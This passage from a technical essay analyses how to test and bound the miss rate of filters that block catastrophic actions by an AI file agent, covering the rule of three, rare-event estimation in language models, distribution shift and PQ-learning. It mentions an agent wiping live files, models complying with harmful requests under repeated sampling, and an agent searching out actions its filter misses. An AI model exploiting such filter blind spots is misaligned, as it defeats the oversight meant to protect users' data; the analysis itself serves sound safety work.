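Whichever guarantee the designers aim for, they also have to test the finished filter. Overall accuracy is almost useless for this, since a filter that blocks nothing is right about 99.999% of the time. They need to measure the miss rate on C, the share of catastrophic actions that the filter allows, but a million logged actions contain only 10 catastrophic ones. The same log contains 10,000 actions in S, so the wide set supplies a thousand times as many forbidden examples for training and testing.

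### The rule of three

Suppose a filter blocks all n catastrophic examples in a test. If the examples are independent and come from the same source as the catastrophic actions the filter will have to block in use, the designers can work out how high the true miss rate, p, could still be.

1. The chance of seeing no misses in n examples is (1 − p)^n.
2. With 95% confidence, the designers can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
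3. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication. To show that a miss rate is below 0.1%, the designers need about 3,000 catastrophic examples with no misses, or about 4,700 if the filter misses one. They would have to log 300 million actions to collect 3,000 catastrophic examples, but only 300,000 actions to collect 3,000 examples of S.

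A test with only a few catastrophic actions is very weak evidence of a filter's miss rate. If a filter catches all five catastrophic actions in a log of 500,000, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Even a perfect score on Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions would only have shown, at the same confidence, a miss rate below 5.6%.

Designers can write catastrophic test cases themselves, but the bound applies only to the mix of cases they thought of. Variants of the same command are not independent, so 3,000 variants may provide little more evidence than one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. If 30 of the 3,000 examples delete databases and the filter catches all 30, the test shows only that the miss rate for database deletions is below about 10%.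 The article also warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody observed look more common than they are. Similarly, a filter that misses one catastrophe in a million still gets a bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean tests, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate.

### What a test on S implies for C

Suppose the filter passes the easier test and the designers conclude that it allows at most 0.1% of S. Let P(miss | S) be the share of actions in S that it allows, harmful or not. If S contains all of C, we can bound the miss rate for C in three steps.

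1. By definition, P(miss | C) = P(miss and C)/P(C).
2. Every catastrophic action that the filter allows is also an action in S that it allows, so P(miss and C) is at most P(miss and S).
3. P(miss and S) = P(miss | S) × P(S).

Therefore

P(miss | C) ≤ P(miss | S) × P(S)/P(C).

In the running example, P(S)/P(C) is 1,000, so a 0.1% miss rate on S means the miss rate on C could be as high as 100%. Out of every million actions, the filter lets through 10 that are in S, and those could be all 10 catastrophes.

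For the inequality to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1% on C, the filter may allow only one action in a million from S. Showing this requires testing the filter on 3 million examples of S without a miss. Collecting that many examples takes a log of 300 million actions, exactly as many as a direct test on C. Widening S further would not help, because making S twice as common doubles both the number of examples in the log and the factor P(S)/P(C). The designers do avoid labeling by hand, since a program can mark 3 million actions as belonging to S without anybody checking for backups.

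If S doesn't cover all of C, we must add the share of C it misses to the bound. For example, if one in ten catastrophic actions is outside S, the bound rises by 10 percentage points, and no test on S can reduce that increase.

### Whether misses gather at the edge of S

The inequality describes the worst case, in which every action the filter wrongly allows is a catastrophe. Designers who favor S expect the mistakes to cluster near its edge, among actions such as overwriting a saved copy of a web page, while catastrophic actions lie deep inside. If the mistakes were unrelated to harm, the miss rate on C would also be 0.1%, or one missed catastrophe per 100 million actions. The rate would be lower if the mistakes do cluster near the edge.

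But this assumption can fail for a particular filter, because an action can be deep inside S in terms of harm and still be close to the edge in the features the filter uses. For example, the agent that followed junctions into 48,218 live files did enormous damage with what looked like a routine cleanup of a test environment.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* describes "hidden stratification", in which a system that is accurate on average does much worse on some subsets of images, particularly rare ones. The difference can exceed 20%. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that misses in mammograms were more likely for architectural distortion, a disturbance in the pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Breast density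 affected false alarms but had no significant association with misses, so checking a subgroup for only one kind of error can overlook problems with the other.

The designers can test the assumption by reviewing the filter's mistakes. In a log of 10 million actions, about 100,000 are in S, and a filter with a 0.1% miss rate allows about 100 of them. Experts need to investigate only those 100. If none is catastrophic, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 missed catastrophes per 10 million actions. Since about 100 actions in such a log are catastrophic, the miss rate on C is at most about 3%, compared with the bound of 100% from the inequality alone. The calculation needs a reasonable estimate of how common C is, which the designers can get by investigating a random sample of S.

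The designers can also sort the examples of S by how much work each action destroyed and compare miss rates. If the assumption is right, the miss rate should fall steadily from saved web pages to irreplaceable archives. Sorting by kind of file or tool may reveal other weak spots, but the designers have to know which groups to look for. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that medical systems can fail on subgroups that do not match the information developers recorded about each image.

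### Long-tailed data and memorization

Misses can also concentrate in kinds of action the learner has hardly seen. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models data as a mixture of subgroups, such as photographs of different species of bird. In long-tailed data, a few subgroups are common and many are rare. The learner doesn't know how common each subgroup is and may be unable to predict its label until it has seen an example from it.

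Feldman calls a label memorized if the learner predicts it well after training on that example but would predict it badly after training on all the others. Suppose a subgroup appears once among n examples. It may make up about 1/n of future cases, so that memorizing its label is worthwhile, or it may be a freak that never comes up again. A single example can't show which, so a learner that wants the best average accuracy has to memorize both. Feldman proved that each such label the learner gets wrong raises its expected error by at least

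τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is the frequency of a random subgroup. This is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once.

For example, Feldman takes 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subgroup is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only example from their subgroup, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With two possible labels, a learner that guesses on these examples gets half of them wrong. That adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points, to a best possible error of 8.5%.

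The exact set C may well have labels of this kind. Whether someone can recover a deleted file depends on backup habits, which differ between photo archives, accounting databases and laboratory records. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of catastrophic deletion, and the learner recognizes each kind only after seeing an example of it. After 100 catastrophic examples, it still misses about 90% of new catastrophes. Getting the miss rate below 0.1% takes about 6,900 examples, which requires a log of 690 million actions, and more if some kinds are much rarer than others.

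One rule that covers every kind avoids the need for memorization, because a learner has to memorize only the labels it can't predict from the rest of the data. If it has learned from deletions of photographs to check whether the agent created the file, it can apply the same check to laboratory records it has never seen. S has this advantage even if catastrophic actions lie close to its edge.

S can also have a long tail, depending on the learner's features. Feldman notes that the subgroups come from the learner's representation and need not match human categories. For example, if a few deletions happen through a synchronization tool whose effects the features don't record, the learner has to memorize that tool separately.

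Limiting memorization, for example by compressing a model or training it to protect privacy, tends to hurt accuracy most on rare subgroups. Feldman cites a case where privacy protection cut accuracy at reading house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. If a team compresses its filter to make it cheaper to run, the filter might therefore miss some of the rarest catastrophes even though its average accuracy barely changes.

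Later experiments support the theory, at least for images. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang looked for memorized examples in standard image collections, including ImageNet, and found that removing them from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the model needed the training image to classify the test image correctly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks.

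Other work is more cautious. The review *SoK* (2023) observes that a learner memorizes useless and mislabeled rare examples along with useful ones, and that the degree of memorization doesn't distinguish them. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), adds that memorizing can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets. Wrong labels are a particular problem for C because even careful annotators can produce more mistaken "forbidden" labels than correct ones, in which case a learner that memorized all of these labels would memorize mostly errors.

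One result favors the exact set. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a learner can combine rare examples it has memorized. A filter trained on C might then recognize a new catastrophe made of two familiar parts, so the 90% figure above may be too pessimistic.

### Subset simulation

With a realistic simulator, designers can estimate the rate of catastrophes without logging hundreds of millions of actions. Engineers have the same problem when they estimate how often an earthquake would make a building fail. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, calculates that estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 10% takes a million ordinary simulations. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000, the rate of C, takes 10 million.

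Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed for such problems, places the rare event F inside a series of wider events, F₁ ⊃ F₂ ⊃ … ⊃ F_m = F. Its probability is then a product of much larger ones:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1)).

For the file agent, the events might be as follows, with invented shares.

| Event | Share of the event above | Actions per million |
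|---|---|---|
| The action changes a file | 10% | 100,000 |
| The agent did not create the file, and the action deletes or overwrites it (S) | 10% | 10,000 |
| There is also no copy on the same disk | 10% | 1,000 |
| There is also no copy on the company's servers | 10% | 100 |
| There is also no copy anywhere else (C) | 10% | 10 |

Each share is easy to estimate. If the samples are independent, about 4,500 simulations for each of the five rows are enough to estimate the product of the shares with a typical error of 10%. That takes about 22,500 simulations in total instead of 10 million.

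The hard part is producing samples inside the narrower events. The usual method needs a score that rises as a simulation gets closer to failure.

1. Run an ordinary batch of simulations and keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
2. Make small random changes to the simulations in that tenth, rejecting changes that fall below the threshold or fail a check that keeps the original probabilities right. Continue until the batch is full again.
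3. Keep the top tenth of the new batch, raise the threshold, and repeat until a good share of the simulations fail.

Simulations made this way resemble one another, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes, so more than 22,500 are needed. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called multilevel splitting.

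Zuev describes the first wide event as a "(very rough) conservative approximation" to the failure, and S is related to C in the same way. Engineers then sample inside the wide event until they reach the failure itself, but a designer who tests only on S stops at the second row of the table, with a factor of 1,000 still unmeasured. To measure missed catastrophes, designers can add a last row for actions that the filter allows. A simulator also removes much of the labeling problem, because the designers decide which simulated files have backups.

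### Rare outputs of language models

Subset simulation is hard to apply to text, partly because there may be no natural score for how close an agent has come to deleting important data. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this problem by using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They estimate the small probability that a random input makes a particular token (a word or part of a word) the model's top prediction. To do this, they repeatedly keep the activations that come closest to producing that token and vary them slightly. The method can estimate probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, but it relies on an approximate description of which activations normally occur.

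Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on which errors matter most. When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly the same, their own method did better on two of three small models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better, so designers worried about catastrophe would probably choose it.

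A second approach is importance sampling, in which researchers alter the model or its inputs to make the rare event common and then correct for the change. Suppose an agent destroys an archive once in a million runs, and an altered version does so once in ten. Each observed deletion counts as 1/100,000 of a deletion. If 100 of 1,000 altered runs destroy the archive, the estimate is 100/100,000 divided by 1,000, or one in a million. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) changed only the inputs, drawing ones that made a chosen token more likely. They compared two such methods with methods that extrapolate from activations. In two sets of tests on small models, the best importance-sampling methods had average errors of 2.2 and 3.2, compared with 6.5 and 6.9 for always guessing the same constant.

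The alteration has to cover every way the event can happen. Suppose the agent also deletes encryption keys nine times in a million runs, but the altered version does so only once in 100 million. A test of 1,000 altered runs will almost certainly include no key deletions, so the estimate will be one catastrophe per million runs when the true rate is ten per million.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make an argument much like the one for a coarse superset. They adjust a model's weights towards an easily measured signal, which they argue must cover the whole rare event but may also cover much else. If the event is that an agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, the signal can be the delete command alone. Harmless deletions only waste samples, because an exact test later discards them, but a catastrophe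 that the signal leaves out may never be sampled.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, by estimating the probability that a given token would appear in a short text. After this training, 128 samples were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth, for probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. For probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the method needed less than 1/800 of the computing time of ordinary sampling, including the training. When three tokens had to appear in any order, it reduced computing time by at most a factor of 11. Yang and colleagues add that a stable estimate does not prove that the altered model's samples cover every way the event can happen.

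*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic failures, using 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74%. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by steering models towards unsafe answers and correcting for the steering. Their method needs access to the model's weights and relies on an automated judge of harmfulness, which can be wrong.

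They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change a model's estimated chance of complying with a request. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of complying was 5 in a trillion, but for one of 25 paraphrases it was about 1 in 700. Estimates for 30% of the paraphrases did predict the worst cases among the other 70%, but the split was random, so the test involved no change in the kinds of request.

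## What happens when conditions change after training

So far, the guarantees and tests for trained filters mostly assume that later actions come from the same source as the training log. That stops being true when an agent moves from laptops to cloud storage, takes on a different job or starts using a new tool. The filter may then miss more catastrophic actions even though it hasn't changed.

### What can change

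*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions of three kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the mix of actions changes, but an action with given features keeps its label. In prior probability shift, forbidden actions become more or less common but look the same as before. In concept shift, the labels change. For a filter, it is more useful to classify changes by whether they affect how often actions occur, what they look like, or which are catastrophic.

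The margin S leaves around C doesn't protect against a change in how often the agent attempts each action. Suppose the filter misses one catastrophic action, the agent deleting its own encryption keys, and a new customer has the agent encrypt 50 times as many archives. That miss may become 50 times as common, however far S extends in other directions. If the filter already blocks all of C, a change in frequency can't cause a miss, but it can make the filter block many more safe actions. When an agent goes from reading files to maintaining code, the share of its actions that fall in S might rise from 1% to 20%.

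Slack can help when actions look different after training. If a new synchronization tool makes a deletion look slightly more like an upload, the filter still blocks the deletion as long as it was far enough inside the blocked region.

Slack can also cover some changes in what counts as catastrophic. If a company cancels its nightly backups, thousands of deletions that used to be recoverable join C. A filter trained on the old C allows nearly all of them, while a filter that has learned S needs no change because they were already in S. But S doesn't help if the agent spends a week computing results and its output becomes the only copy, because S excludes deletions of files the agent created in the same task.

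These changes often happen together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider it insufficient for common tasks to assume either covariate shift or prior probability shift alone. A company that moves to the cloud may well replace its tools and backups in the same week.

### A bound based on how far actions move

Let M be the missed part of C, the catastrophic actions that the filter allows. Let P be the distribution of actions in training and Q the distribution later. Imagine turning P into Q by moving actions through the space of features. The Wasserstein distance W is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan for doing this. For any distance γ > 0,

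Q(M) ≤ P(actions within γ of M) + W/γ.

The proof is short.

1. The cheapest plan pairs each training action X with a later action Y, and the average distance between them is W.
2. If Y is in M, then either X was within γ of M or X and Y are at least γ apart.
3. At most a share W/γ of the pairs can be at least γ apart, or the average distance would exceed W. This is Markov's inequality, which *A Theoretical Framework for OOD Robustness in Transformers using Gevrey Classes* (2025) applies to paired points in the same way.
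4. Adding the two possibilities gives the bound.

For example, suppose one action in 100,000 moves by 10 units and the rest stay where they are. W is then at most 0.0001. If only 2 training actions per million are within 5 units of M, setting γ = 5 gives a bound of 2 + 20 = 22 missed catastrophes per million actions.

Now suppose M consists of deletions of encryption keys, and 20,000 actions per million are deletions of temporary files exactly 1 unit away from M. With γ = 5, the bound rises to about 2%. Designers can choose γ to minimize the bound, but even the best value here, just under 1, gives about 102 per million. This is close to the true worst case, because the average action moves by only 0.0001 if 100 of the 20,000 temporary-file deletions in every million actions become key deletions. Making S wider elsewhere would not improve the bound, because the bound depends on how many training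 actions lie near M.

Even 22 per million is more than the 10 catastrophic actions per million in the original log. With γ = 5, a bound of 1 per million requires W to be at most 0.000005, even if no training action lies near M. That would allow only one action in two million to move by 10 units.

The width of S does matter when we apply the same argument to catastrophic actions alone. Let W_C be the average distance these actions move. The later miss rate on C is at most the share of catastrophic training actions within γ of the allowed region, plus W_C/γ. If all catastrophic training actions were more than 10 units inside the blocked region and they move by 0.5 units on average, the filter misses at most 5% of later catastrophes. If they were only known to be more than 1 unit inside, the bound rises to 50%.

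If no catastrophic action moves by more than 10 units, the filter misses none of them. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this stronger kind of assumption, limiting how far any example with a given label can move. But designers can't check such a limit, or measure W_C, without collecting catastrophic actions from after conditions change.

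W is easier to measure because it requires no labels. However, in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) warn that the usual estimate of a closely related distance tends to be too high when there are many features, and they provide a correction. They also show that the usual measure of concept shift fails when later actions fall outside the range of the training data, because those actions have no old label to compare with the new one. Their alternative compares each later action with the training actions that the optimal transport plan pairs it with.

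### Distance and danger

These bounds depend on how well the features that define distance capture differences in safety. If a filter reads only the text of commands, it may place the cleanup that followed junctions into live files very close to a harmless one. Plaut and colleagues also assume that similar situations are similarly safe, although their agent does not have to know which features make this true.

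Having many features can also put errors close to most inputs, even when errors are rare. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a neural network to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same center and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search for errors found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the errors were missed catastrophes, P(M) would be tiny, but nearly every training action might be within 0.25 of M, which would make the bound useless at γ = 0.25.

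Lowering the error rate does surprisingly little to increase the average distance from an input to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues proved an upper limit on this distance for any classifier on this task. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from 1% to 1 in 10 million raises the limit only from about 0.10 to 0.23.

It is unclear how far this applies to real filters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical failures by itself, and *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives examples in which robust classifiers exist because the data are concentrated in small regions. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the search found no errors below 100 dimensions. A simpler network designed for the task learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. With one million, its boundary was wrong in 325 of 500 directions,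 although its estimated error rate was about 1 in 10^20. A rule for S that depends on a few features could therefore avoid the problem, if the learner finds that rule rather than one that merely agrees with it almost everywhere.

Designers can also avoid distances altogether by comparing rules. A standard bound, which Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, restates and improves, says that a filter's later error is at most the sum of three terms:

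- its training error;
- the joint error, which is the lowest total of training error and later error that any single rule in the class achieves;
- the discrepancy, which is the largest increase, from training to later use, in how often the filter disagrees with some rule in the class.

Removing rules from the class can only lower the discrepancy or leave it unchanged, but it can raise the joint error. If a single feature still defines S after the change, the joint error is zero and computing the discrepancy takes only 100 comparisons. Suppose the filter has learned S, and the rule it disagrees with most is "block the delete command". If they disagree on 0.1% of training actions and 4% of later ones, the discrepancy is 3.9 percentage points. Stavropoulos shows that a different training objective can remove the training error from the bound, up to a small ε. The joint error remains, and designers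 generally can't estimate it without labels for later actions.

### PQ-learning

If the change can be arbitrary, no general guarantee is possible for a filter that must classify every action. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model called PQ-learning, in which the learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled ones from the new distribution Q. The learner may also reject an action instead of classifying it, which for a filter means blocking the action. With high probability, it must misclassify at most a fraction ε of actions from Q and reject at most a fraction ε of actions from P.

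The learner needs both the ability to reject actions and access to unlabelled examples. If every training action was a read, the log contains no information about deletions, so the filter must be able to reject them. The unlabelled examples matter because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it, and each repetition may look normal on its own. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which could miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. A single new scan might not stand out, but a large group of similar ones would.

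The limit on rejections applies to P because no learner can promise few rejections on a Q that may be completely unfamiliar. The two rejection rates are still connected by the total variation distance, TV, which is the smallest share of training actions that one would have to replace to turn P into Q:

rejections on Q ≤ rejections on P + TV.

If the filter rejects 1% of training actions and the total variation distance (TV) between the training distribution P and the later distribution Q is 20%, the filter rejects at most 21% of later actions. If P and Q have nothing in common, TV is 100% and this bound no longer limits rejections. With the same 1% rejection rate in training, rejected actions that are at most three times as common as they were in training make up at most 3% of all later actions, whatever the TV is.

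Goldwasser and colleagues' learner, Rejectron, starts with a rule that fits the training labels. It then searches the class for other rules that match the first on the training log but differ from it on many new actions, and it rejects the actions on which they differ. A related method trained on lower-case handwritten letters and was then tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. It classified accurately and rejected mostly capitals.

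For a class of VC dimension d, the number of labelled examples Rejectron needs grows roughly as d/ε², compared with d/ε when conditions don't change. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some classes require the larger number. For the one-feature class, with d = 6, their guarantee requires about 8 million labelled actions to keep rejections on P below 1% and errors on Q below 2%. The ten-clause class has a dimension of at least 120, so the same guarantee requires at least 20 times as many.

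This makes exact labels for C even less attractive. Catching nine-tenths of C takes a thousand times as many examples as catching nine-tenths of S if the number needed grows as 1/ε, and a million times as many if it grows as 1/ε². But the tenth of S that is missed could still contain all of C.

PQ-learning also assumes that the labelling rule stays the same. That assumption is more plausible for S, which depends on who created a file, than for C, which changes when somebody cancels a backup. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of actions in both periods, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √η. For η = 1 in 10,000, that is about 1%, ignoring constants.

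A filter that permits only the smallest rectangle around the approved examples, or one that blocks whenever the surviving rules disagree, needs no new examples to avoid missing catastrophic actions when the mix of actions changes. This guarantee holds unless the true rule changes, though either filter can end up blocking far more actions.

### Slice-and-Dice

Rejectron relies on a learner that can find the most accurate rule under arbitrary labels, which can take an impractical amount of computation. The Slice-and-Dice method, from Kalai and Kanade's *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), instead uses a reliable learner, which has to avoid only one kind of error.

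1. Train an ordinary filter on the labelled log.
2. Separate ("slice") the actions it allows from those it blocks. To guard against misses, only the allowed ones matter.
3. Build an artificial data set from allowed actions. Half come from the old log with their true labels, and half are new actions, all labelled "forbidden" whether or not they are.
4. Have the reliable learner find a rule that flags as many of the "forbidden" examples as possible but almost none of the old harmless ones. Reject everything that the rule flags ("dice").
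5. Repeat with the new actions that remain. Stop when few are left or the latest rule flags hardly any of them.

With ε = 0.01, this takes at most about 920 rounds. It works because the learner's possible rules include the true rule, which flags all the new forbidden actions and none of the old harmless ones. So as long as many forbidden actions remain among the new actions, the reliable learner must find a rule that flags a good number of actions, and the process continues. When it stops, few missed forbidden actions can be left.

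The artificial labels don't require the learner to reject every new action, most of which are probably harmless. If new harmless actions look like old ones, the learner can't flag them without also flagging the old ones.

Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that an efficient PQ-learner gives an efficient reliable learner. Given noisy data, the reliable learner runs the PQ-learner with the examples labelled "allowed" as the training log and those labelled "forbidden" as the new, unlabelled actions. A rule that forbids whatever the PQ-learner rejects or forbids then meets the definition of reliable learning. The two problems are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

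This places PQ-learning between learning with clean labels and learning with arbitrary ones. Parity rules, which check whether an odd number of chosen features are present, show that PQ-learning can be easier than learning with arbitrary labels. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities from noisy labels, and some cryptography depends on this being hard. But a PQ-learner can use algebra to find which new examples have labels that follow from the training data, and reject the other examples.

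PQ-learning can be harder than learning with clean labels. For example, rules that forbid an action when it meets every condition on a list are easy to learn from clean data, but an efficient PQ-learner for them would also solve the general problem of learning rules made of many clauses. That problem was still open when Klivans, Patel and colleagues wrote *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026).

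### What newer theory changes

Klivans and colleagues proved that rejecting the new conditions as a whole, so that the agent doesn't work there, is in general no easier than rejecting single actions. If a learner can tell that a batch of new actions differs from the old ones, their method turns it into a weak test for single actions and then combines many such tests into a PQ-learner. Linear rules are therefore hard to learn in either model when the training distribution is arbitrary, even with a margin. A wide gap keeps the perceptron's mistakes low when conditions stay the same, but it does not make an efficient guarantee possible when they change.

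The same work shows that the learner can avoid this difficulty by asking for labels on actions of its own choosing before deployment. It can then efficiently PQ-learn linear rules under any training distribution. It uses the labels to estimate the boundary's orientation, then classifies only actions far enough from the boundary. This favours S, because a short program can label millions of invented file operations, while each question about C may require someone to investigate backups.

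Learning is also easier when the training distribution is well-behaved. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) studies rules with s clauses over d features, where every combination of features is equally likely in training. Its PQ-learner takes about d^O(log² s) steps, versus about d^O(√s) for earlier methods, and nearly matches the best guarantees for learning without a change in conditions. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) reports similarly close guarantees for some neural networks that predict numbers, when the learner may reject the new conditions altogether. Real logs are far less uniform, so designers can't count on these results for the ten-clause class.

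An agent also acts in sequences, and each action affects what it faces next. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) found in *Learning When to Stop* that applying PQ-learning separately to each step multiplies the number of demonstrations their guarantee requires by the square of the number of steps, which is 10,000 for a 100-step task. Their alternative compares the agent's policy with a small set of other policies that fit the same demonstrations, and stops the agent as soon as one of them would act differently. If the policies are deterministic and the total possible loss on a task is fixed, the number of demonstrations required no longer depends on the task's length. The guarantee doesn't count losses after the agent stops, so it doesn't cover the harm if an agent stops after deleting the originals but before writing the copies.

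### When the agent searches

The most damaging change may come from the agent itself. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring permitted action can pick one in M, however rare M was in training. W and TV can then both be large, so neither bound rules out such a choice.

PQ-learning handles repeated mistakes better than an ordinary filter does. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the trained rule chooses the whole batch of new actions, because the learner decides what to reject after seeing the batch. But the guarantee limits only the share of errors, so an error rate of 0.1% in a batch of a million actions allows 1,000 catastrophes. The learner also has to see the batch before the agent carries it out, because rejecting the deletion of an archive afterwards wouldn't restore it. Later checks are more useful in the case Goldwasser and colleagues suggest,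 where a website could run its image detector once a day and remove offensive pictures already posted.

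## How simplicity depends on the features a learner uses

About 9,200 examples were enough to learn S because one of the file agent's 100 features recorded whether an action deletes or overwrites a file the agent did not create. Without that feature, S would contain the same actions, but the shortest rule for it using the other features would be longer, or no exact rule would exist. How simple a set is depends on the representation, which is the list of features the learner uses to describe each action.

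### A tilted square

Suppose an agent archives old files by writing copies and then deleting the originals. The designers permit a batch if the amounts written and deleted total between 10 and 30 gigabytes and differ by at most 10. If the learner's features are the sum and the difference, the rule takes four tests, one for each end of the two ranges. The permitted batches form a square standing on one corner when the amount written is plotted against the amount deleted.

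Now suppose the learner can only compare each raw amount with fixed limits. A single upright rectangle inside the square can cover at most half of it. To cover 99% of the square without permitting anything outside, the learner needs about 200 upright strips, each with its own limits. Neither pair of features is better in general, because a square that is upright in the raw amounts takes four tests on those amounts but about 200 strips in sums and differences.

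The earlier figure of about 2,400 approved examples for a rectangle came from a proof that relies on the strips along its four sides. Mohri warns in *Foundations of Machine Learning* that such arguments are hard to extend to other shapes. The proof covers the tilted square only if the learner's axes are tilted too. With upright axes, the learner must estimate hundreds of limits.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same problem affects ordinary words. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

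In *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, Speaks (2006) considers three possible faults in "grue": it refers to a time, it needs a definition in terms of other words, and it does not name a natural property. The first two depend on the starting vocabulary. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", blue before the date and green after it. Somebody who starts with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green".

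A software team could create such a feature by accident. Suppose "operation code 7" in an agent's log means a deletion before a January update and a read afterwards, while code 3 means the reverse. If every forbidden action in December's log is a deletion, "block code 7" and "block deletions" fit that log equally well. Each rule needs only one feature, provided the learner has that feature. After the update, "block code 7" blocks reads and allows deletions, and no number of examples from December could have distinguished the two rules.

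### The invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, may seem to avoid this problem, but it depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

We can prove this by writing an interpreter for V in the language U and putting it in front of the shortest V program for x. This gives a U program for x that is longer than the V program by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

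The constant can easily be larger than the difference between two rules. In the earlier table, picking out S took 6.6 bits and picking out C took 181, about 174 more, while even a 1,000-byte interpreter is 8,000 bits long. If the table's figures were program lengths in U, the theorem would allow C to be far simpler than S in V, and V could even have a one-symbol instruction that means C. At ε = 0.001, where each extra bit adds about 693 examples to the finite-class bound, 8,000 bits add about 5.5 million. The constant is negligible only for objects whose descriptions are much longer than the interpreter.

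But designers can't make C easy to learn by inventing a symbol for it. The filter has to compute each feature for a new action before the action runs, and it can't tell whether a backup exists just because C has a shorter name. A set's simplicity should therefore be judged in terms of features the filter can measure.

### Learning with a wider class of rules

The form a learner's rule must take can also determine whether the learner can find one in a reasonable time. A 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) rule has three lists of conditions and blocks any action that meets every condition on at least one list. A k-term DNF rule has k lists. The lists can be any length, unlike those in the ten-clause class.

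In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved that when k is 2 or more, no efficient method can learn k-term DNF rules if its answer must also be a k-term DNF rule, unless R = NP. If R = NP, randomized algorithms could quickly solve a large family of problems widely believed to be hard, such as coloring the points of a network with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. Sharan and Wen work through the proof for three lists in *Lecture 9* (2021).

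1. Give each point in the network its own yes-or-no feature. For each point, create a forbidden example with that feature off and all the others on. For each line, create an allowed example with the features of its two ends off and all the others on.
2. If a valid coloring exists, so does a three-list rule that fits the examples. The red list requires the feature of every point that isn't red, and the other two lists follow the same pattern. Each point's example meets the list for its own color. A line's example meets no list, because its ends differ in color and every list therefore requires at least one of the two missing features.
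3. Any three-list rule that fits the examples also gives a valid coloring. Color each point according to a list that its example meets. If a line joined two points of the same color, both points' examples would meet the same list. Those examples have opposite values for the two points' features, so the list can't mention either feature. The line's example would then meet the list too, but the rule has to allow it.
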